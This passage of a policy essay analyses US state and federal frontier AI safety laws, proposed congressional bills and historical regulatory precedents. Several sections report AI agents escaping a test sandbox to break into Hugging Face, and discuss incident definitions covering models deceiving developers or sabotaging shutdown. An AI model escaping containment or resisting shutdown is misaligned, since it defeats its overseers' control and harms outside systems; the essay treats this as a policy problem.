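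The legislatures of both states had voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, but each state's governor stopped the ban. Hochul's decision suggests that a governor will accept a disclosure law without an expert report, especially when a larger state has already tried the wording. It also suggests that legislators may not be the main obstacle to stricter laws. A company can lobby one governor more easily than a few hundred legislators, and voters tend to hold a governor responsible for the whole state's economy.

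### Illinois adds an audit

By 2026 the division among the companies had shifted further in the states' favour, with OpenAI joining Anthropic in supporting Illinois' SB 315. Dougherty reports that the state House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Some campaigners promoted the idea in more than one state. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, was one of SB 53's sponsors, according to the California Legislature, and its policy director, Scott Wisor, helped to shape the Illinois bill.

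SB 315 restores the annual audit that Newsom had vetoed and Hochul had removed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, not in 2027 as The Paypers reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

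TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a fair worry, and California began to address it in September 2026 with two more laws. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 813 sets up private "independent verification organisations" to assess models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. Fathom, the group run by Andrew Freedman, sponsored SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

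| Law | Main requirements | Who it covers | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No release of unreasonably risky models; shutdown ability; annual audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Attorney general; 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support |
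| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Same as SB 53 | Attorney general and a state AI office; $1 million, then $3 million | Industry lobbied to weaken it; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result |
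| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it; TechNet objected to the audits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Private assessment of models; registry of auditors | Developers that volunteer; AI auditors | Government Operations Agency runs the SB 813 scheme; joining is voluntary | Trade associations opposed SB 813 |

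### Do these laws restrict developers?

The three disclosure laws restrict developers only indirectly. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. If its framework rules out releasing a model that can guide an attack on a water utility, the state can fine it for releasing one. But the developer writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

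The Illinois audit has the same limit. Wisor told Dougherty that it checks whether a developer has followed its framework, and that a model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" even if its developer passes. Next, he wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release.

The laws also define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally counts only if it is catastrophic. New York uses the same definition. Nobody was hurt when the agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to California only if a model had deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own without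 a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

A flaw found before it causes harm would not normally count as an incident either, so the imagined regulator might learn about the water-utility problem only from a whistleblower or from the developer's own published assessment. Disclosure can still support stricter rules later. If developers' reports show that they keep finding such flaws and releasing the models anyway, legislators will have better evidence for a ban than they had in 2024.

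### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most AI laws. To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, senators turned this moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and seventeen Republican governors objected to the Senate's. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

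Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that vote suggests, because even Cruz, its main Senate supporter, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Supporters tried to attach a similar ban to a defence bill that autumn and failed. The Republican governors and attorneys general were probably decisive, because Republicans controlled both chambers and could otherwise have ignored the Democratic states.

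President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing federal money for broadband, Government Technology reported. The order did not cancel any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. The threat did not deter the states with the most ambitious plans, though it may have discouraged others. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

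The Justice Department's task force would have a difficult case against SB 53 or the laws modelled on it. It could argue that they unlawfully burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were outside the state. It could also argue that federal law displaces the state laws, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI that could do so. The developers' free-speech argument is stronger, at least against the duty to describe catastrophic risks.

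The known lawsuits have challenged other kinds of AI law. xAI challenged California's training-data law and, in April 2026, sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in the Colorado case. That month, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still described the California and New York safety laws only as possible "prime targets". Both remained law in December 2026.

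Opponents have also tried to influence who writes the laws. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that political groups focused on AI, some of which favour regulation, had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August 2026. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost his bid for Congress in 2026.

### Enforcement so far

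The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026, but the state keeps incident reports out of its public records, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often developers have reported incidents.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and a public dispute has already shown this to be a weakness. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not ask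 a court to decide who was right.

Attorneys general have acted more visibly under older laws. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images of real people that users had made with its Grok model, and days later ordered the company to stop. In April, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a university shooting, even though Florida has no law like SB 53. But these cases began after people had been harmed, while the new laws are meant to reveal dangers earlier.

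Enforcement may increase after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The Florida case suggests that Republicans may also bring such investigations.

### One national rule or several state ones?

Developers have long argued that a single federal law would be better than different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), already describes an "emerging patchwork". The federal government also has more specialists and can use secret intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons. There is also a democratic argument for a federal law. California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but, legislators estimate, 40% of its AI market, so developers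 will probably follow their rules everywhere, including in states such as Texas, whose voters have no say in them.

The states' main reply is that Congress has not acted. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". The state laws are also similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. Their incident-reporting deadlines differ, but a developer can meet them all by reporting to each state within 72 hours. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the three states could help create a "de facto national direction of travel", although the company still preferred a federal law.

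The patchwork complaint is therefore weak against these three laws. It would be much stronger if many states wrote conflicting rules, such as one requiring models to refuse requests that another required them to answer. The democratic argument would also be stronger against a ban, because a Texan loses little when California makes a developer publish a safety report but would lose a product if California could stop its release nationwide.

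The states favour uniform rules within their own borders. SB 53 bars Californian cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic AI risks, and SB 315 does the same to cities in Illinois. All three states also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that officials have recognised as at least equally strict. Illinois allows this only if the federal rules include independent audits. The states therefore accept a role for federal rules, but they have refused to give up their own laws without a federal replacement. The moratorium of 2025 offered none, while a bill that House Democrats were redrafting in November 2026 would displace only state laws weaker than its own rules.

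## Why has the US Congress not yet given a regulator power over frontier AI?

Many earlier safety laws followed the kind of incident that occurred in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on two of them escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic soon disclosed similar break-ins by its own models.

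On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Both proposals predated the scandal. The printed text of the Kill Switch bill is dated 13 July, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft its sponsors had released in June. Congress therefore had a visible harm, a worried public and bills ready to use, which are the conditions for a policy window in Kingdon's theory, but it had still passed no frontier AI law by early December.

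### Three proposals for stopping a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Incidents would include ten deaths, $100 million of damage, or a system sabotaging a shutdown or pursuing a goal nobody had given it. If the department found that one had occurred, it could order the company to restrict or stop the system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

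The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, internal use and release if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement, and would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer demanded one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

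Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had followed it, except on constitutional claims. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, and a suspension of that length under the Act could begin and end before a judge considered it.

Anthropic wrote the third proposal and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, because the draft would not let them stop one on their own authority. No other agency could act under the draft.

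| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asked |
| What they would have to find | A serious incident has already occurred | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk with similar thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
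| Who could receive an order | Companies that earned at least $500 million from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest developers, by training size and by revenue or research spending |
| State laws displaced | None | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Some rules on the same three subjects |

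The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the FRONTIER Act would displace. The bill's wording is less clear. It forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties it created in 2025 are not new. In return, the states would get a federal law that is stricter than their own in several ways. A developer that failed to publish a safety framework for a week could owe $7 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties.

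The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework. However, officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, a weakness that would grow as training became more efficient.

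### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

Even if all three bills had been law in July, the one that seems to fit the breach best, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have applied. It counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. OpenAI could answer that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The drafters may not have foreseen the problem, since they had a text before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

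The revenue test creates another gap. To be covered, a company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and a model that first went on sale in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. A court might instead count the revenue of the whole ChatGPT service. The department could also fix this gap by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definition of a covered company every year, but only Congress could remove the exception for tests.

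The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, does cover unreleased models, because it applies to development and internal use. But the Secretary would have to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The breach caused neither, so the Secretary would have to argue that agents able to breach Hugging Face could do something much worse to a hospital network. The bill makes this easier by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, so the Secretary could claim that the risk was already present even if the harm might be months away. OpenAI would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless.

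Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make much the same case, but to a judge and before it could stop anything. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but she might well refuse, because nobody has good estimates of how often a breach like this one leads to a catastrophe.

The three bills would treat the flawed model from the water-utility example differently. Under the Kill Switch bill, Homeland Security could not order it withdrawn, because no incident has occurred. Commerce could restrict it under the FRONTIER Act if an attack could seriously injure more than fifty people, and could ask a judge to do so under Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act is therefore the best designed of the three for acting before harm. Homeland Security could, however, respond to a smaller loss of control, provided it happened outside a test.

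None of these powers would have stopped the July attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The FRONTIER Act would at least have required OpenAI to report the incident then, because its definition of a critical incident is broader than California's and includes any loss of control of a frontier model.

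### Why companies ask for rules

Anthropic would have to obey the law it drafted, and parts of the draft suit it. After its clashes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026, it proposed rules under which the Pentagon could not suspend a model and Commerce would need a judge's approval to do so. The draft would also replace several state rules with a single federal one. Its threshold for blocking a model is very high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents developers had recently disclosed caused enough harm to meet it.

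Anthropic's position on state AI laws has changed less than it may appear. In 2025 it lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium on these laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if its draft federal AI safety bill would be a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

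A company can also ask for rules because it wants to be more careful than competition allows. Suppose two developers would each like three more months to test a new model. If only one waits, it loses $3 billion of sales to the other, but a law that makes both wait would prevent that loss. A company can therefore sincerely call for such a law while refusing to wait without it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this kind of appeal in September, when he publicly asked the whole industry to slow down.

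Companies that ask for regulation may want a weak law to prevent a strong one, or an expensive law to hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic's draft would exempt smaller developers, so the suspicion that it is meant to hurt them doesn't fit well. The suspicion that it is meant to prevent a stronger law is harder to dismiss. As with the meatpackers of 1906, the terms a company fights over are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. If Anthropic backed the FRONTIER Act's stronger emergency power despite its own experience in June, that would be good evidence of sincerity.

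A company's public position on regulation can differ from the policies its leaders fund. In June, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules instead of state laws. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after many employees objected.

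### Money and votes in the 2026 election

Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, both work through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First wants stricter regulation. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group's donors include Amodei, and Anthropic has given millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

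Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Leading the Future won with 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85%), and Public First with 10 of 17 (59%). A tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts spending by all AI super PACs lower, at $79 million, perhaps because it counts only money tied to particular races.

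Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it put much of its money into safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning, and eight who each had a 40% chance, would expect about 41 wins out of 48 even if its money changed no votes. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

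The contested races are better evidence, though there were few of them. The largest was the June Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the result was not a vote against regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that Republicans normally hold.

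The money may have had effects that a win rate doesn't measure. A donor may want access to a legislator who was going to win anyway, and a large attack on one candidate may frighten others. Still, politicians did not reliably support the positions of the donors who helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First's winners are probably a better guide to what Congress will propose, since they include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

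In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That question combined two subjects, so it would count voters angry about electricity bills together with voters afraid of rogue agents. It also did not measure how many people would have voted differently if neither had been an issue. The poll is good evidence that legislators can support AI regulation without much fear of voters, but weaker evidence that voters chose this Congress to get it.

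### What still blocks a law

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Trump is therefore the largest obstacle to a strong law. He sees the industry as vital to the stock market and to competition with China, and he dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". The FRONTIER Act would also limit his power, because it would become the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. His administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did in June, unless it gave a different reason, such as ordinary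 espionage. Trump can already pressure developers informally, so he has little to gain from a statute with hearings, deadlines and written findings.

Supporters of a federal law disagree about **preemption**, or whether it should override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026), and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Over the next seven weeks, the sponsors narrowed the clause to catastrophic risks, so that it no longer blocked state laws on subjects such as children's safety and privacy. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases.

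Trahan went further in November and proposed to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of the month. The industry wants a federal law largely because it would replace the states' laws, so a version that lets California add stricter rules gives companies and their Republican allies much less reason to support it. Concessions to Democrats on this point are therefore likely to lose Republican votes, and a bill needs support from both parties. The Kill Switch bill avoids the dispute by leaving state law alone, which may be its main political advantage.

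**Committee rivalry** is a less visible obstacle. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees and the Kill Switch bill to a third. A special AI committee could combine them, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled one out. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own territory, as Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Senators also have a draft of their own, by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

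**The legislative calendar** makes delay more likely. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Congress then left for the election campaign. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors must start again. Lieu wanted his bill passed in the remaining weeks, but legislators were also dealing with a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and with limits on chip exports. Many Democrats also have reason to wait because they will have more votes in January.

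The calendar problem will ease by itself, and party leaders could settle the committee disputes. Preemption is harder to resolve because the disagreement is about the law's purpose. A bargain is possible, such as a federal ceiling on reporting rules in exchange for a strong emergency power, but Democrats may not accept it while they are gaining seats and states are passing laws without their help. Another disaster might change Trump's position, although the breaches of 2026 did not.

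### What the executive branch does without a statute

The government has already stopped a frontier model without a new law. The June suspension of Claude Fable 5 followed an order from the Commerce Department, which was worried about a possible way round the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

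The end of the suspension looked much like an approval process. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, the other suspended model, to some "trusted" American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Anthropic similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

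Trump has otherwise relied on promises from AI companies. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that consists largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. AP reported that the accord left later regulation possible, while Trump encouraged "self-policing". In October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Clayton can coordinate agencies, but neither he nor the president can give them powers that Congress has not granted.

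The Federal Trade Commission has more legal power. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The commission cannot license models, but it can demand documents and sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken public promise as deception. It could in principle treat a developer the same way for advertising its commitments under the accord and then ignoring them. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss any commissioner who wants to bring such a case against his wishes.

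## How far do the historical cases apply to frontier AI?

Congress passed drug and car safety laws after visible harms, but it has not passed a frontier AI law since the Hugging Face breach. This is partly because AI differs from medicines and cars in some way that matters, and partly because visible harm has always led to legislation less reliably than the historical cases suggest.

### How people misread old cases

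People looking for precedents for advanced AI had mostly chosen them by intuition, according to *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). The paper instead searched US federal agencies systematically and scored each on five measures, such as the share of staff with doctorates and the fines the agency had imposed on large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored highest, well ahead of the Federal Reserve.

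Searching for high scorers is a better way to start, but it leaves out regulators that never gained much power. It is also little help in explaining individual fights, because strong regulators can lose them, as the EPA did when a court threw out its asbestos ban. Anderson-Samways and colleagues dropped a sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, because they could not get valid results for it, though it may be the most important measure for frontier AI.

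Hindsight makes past outcomes look more certain than they were. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). Nobody at the time had good grounds to believe that the treaties against the spread of these weapons were bound to work, or that the danger was not great, but someone who knows the outcome may conclude either.

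The last event before a law is also not necessarily its cause. In July 1852 the wreck of the steamboat *Henry Clay* near New York killed at least seventy people, and Congress passed its second steamboat law 33 days later. But the law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that deadlier wrecks in the previous five years had produced no law, and suggests that this one drew more attention because it happened near a city and killed prominent people. By then, the engineer Alfred Guthrie had also inspected about 200 steamboats, and the Senate had printed his recommendations. The wreck probably affected when the law passed more than what it contained.

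### The cases side by side

The table includes defeats as well as victories. "Sudden" harm became known all at once, while "slow" harm built up over years. "New" means the measure created the body that would enforce it.

| Measure | Proposal ready | Visible harm | Capable agency | Industry divided | Direct cost to users | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat law, 1838 | Yes, mostly ignored | Sudden | No | Unclear | No | In force, little effect |
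| Steamboat law, 1852 | Yes | Sudden | New | Unclear | No | In force, fewer deaths |
| Meat inspection law, 1906 | Partly | Scandal | Yes | Partly | No | In force |
| Drug law, 1938 | Yes | Sudden | Yes | No | No | In force |
| Drug law, 1962 | Yes | Sudden | Yes | No | Hidden delays | In force |
| Car safety law, 1966 | Yes | Slow, then a scandal | New | No | Hidden in the price | In force |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Yes | Slow | Partly | Unclear | On every trip | Banned |
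| Cambridge DNA research law, 1977 | Yes | None | New | Scientists were | No | In force |
| Saccharin ban, 1977 | Yes | None in people | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Children's advertising rule, 1978 | Yes | Slow | Yes | No | Very little | Abandoned |
| Asbestos ban, 1989 | Yes | Slow | Partly | No | Little | Mostly void |
| Supplement rules, 1991 | Yes | Little | Yes | No | Less than feared | Agency weaker than before |
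| Tobacco rule, 1996 | Yes | Slow | Yes | No | Little | Void |
| Ergonomics rule, 2000 | Yes | Slow | Yes | No | No | Cancelled, never replaced |
| Stockholm road charge, 2006 | Yes | Slow | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | In force |
| Consumer finance bureau, 2010 | Yes | Sudden | New | Partly | No | Working |

Legislators or voters adopted nine of these measures, and eight of those were still working after ten years. Agencies adopted or proposed the other seven under existing laws, and all failed. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but the choice of cases exaggerates it. Agencies issue thousands of rules, and historians mostly write about the contested ones. The cyclamate ban and the first car safety standards were also agency decisions, and both lasted.

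Sudden harm or scandal came before seven of the measures, and six of those lasted. Only two of the other nine lasted. But all seven were laws, so it is hard to tell whether the harm or the legislature's explicit approval made those six last. The Cambridge and Stockholm measures survived without a disaster, which suggests that approval matters by itself, but both were local.

Having a prepared proposal does not distinguish the regulators that succeeded from those that failed. The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration each spent about ten years on a rule that then failed. Capable agencies can also fail. The FDA gained power in 1938 and 1962 but lost the fights over saccharin, supplements and tobacco. The best evidence that an agency's capacity makes an existing law work comes from a single industry, steamboats, for which Congress first required weak inspection and later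 strong inspection.

The case for dividing the industry rests mainly on the meatpackers, with some support from the small banks that won exemptions from the consumer finance bureau's supervision. The recent state AI laws fit the same pattern but are too new for a ten-year test. The evidence on direct burdens on users is nearly as limited. Congress overruled the two measures that people felt most directly, the seat-belt interlock and the saccharin ban, while Stockholm's voters kept their congestion charge.

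The ten-year limit also affects which cases pass the test. The consumer finance bureau passes in 2020, but it lost about a third of its staff five years later. The tobacco rule fails, although Congress gave the FDA the necessary power in the thirteenth year.

### What studies of AI have concluded

Most writers on precedents for AI ask which kind of regulation would suit the technology, not how a regulator could win the power to impose it. Vermeer, of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that governments can control physical things much more easily than knowledge or software, and that controls work better when the main parties agree on their purpose.

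The history of encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, supports both conclusions. In 1979 the National Security Agency began working with American academics, who agreed to a limited security review of their research. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption, while the government kept restricting exports of strong encryption products. Determined foreign users got them anyway, and American firms seem to have lost sales to foreign competitors. The government dropped most of the controls within a few years of a 1996 report that criticized them. Products with deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption remained in use, and researchers were still finding security flaws linked to it in 2023.

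Genetic engineering is a more hopeful example. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments, the kind that Cambridge later restricted. About 140 people, including scientists, lawyers and journalists, met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Later appeals for restraint in editing human embryos were less successful, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to the narrower, more technical questions at Asilomar. He doubts that a pause in AI research could work without similar agreement, and notes that many people who signed a 2023 appeal for one ignored it.

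His emphasis on agreement is hard to reconcile with the car law of 1966 or the drug law of 1962, which most of the industry opposed. The difference may be that his examples often involve expert knowledge, which a government cannot control without the experts' help. Frontier AI resembles both kinds of case. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it needs the company's engineers to explain what the model can do.

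*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* favours binding rules more strongly. It recommends detailed laws, a central regulator with technical experts, and rules on how people use a technology as well as how companies build it. The steamboat law of 1871, for example, let inspectors limit the number of passengers on a boat. The paper criticises California's vetoed SB 1047 for leaving technical details to officials, but it also recommends rules that adapt quickly, and legislatures can rarely write detailed laws and update them quickly. The steamboat law of 1852 came close to combining detail with flexibility because it set a pressure test in the statute and left other rules to the inspectors.

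In a 2024 working paper for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, Susan Dudley asks whether AI needs a new system of regulation or whether existing powers can deal with some of its risks. She draws preliminary lessons from commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. All three technologies flourished, so they cannot show how often regulation has stopped a promising one. Their histories also differ, since American agencies mostly regulated biotechnology under laws they already had, whereas the aviation industry asked for a new federal safety law in the 1920s because crashes were frightening customers away.

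*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds as many failures as successes in earlier technology regulation. Many companies joined a federal scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Aviation companies have done better with a system in which Mitre, a nonprofit research organisation, collects incident reports and passes them on anonymously. These cases give reason to doubt that voluntary AI agreements will produce much information unless companies can report without harming themselves.

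Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, argues that a comparison can help even when two technologies are very different. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. An AI agreement that froze the current ranking of countries could fail for the same reason. Hatz also values such plans because they make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. People do use history this way, but that does not make the ideas more likely to work.

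### Where AI differs from medicines and cars

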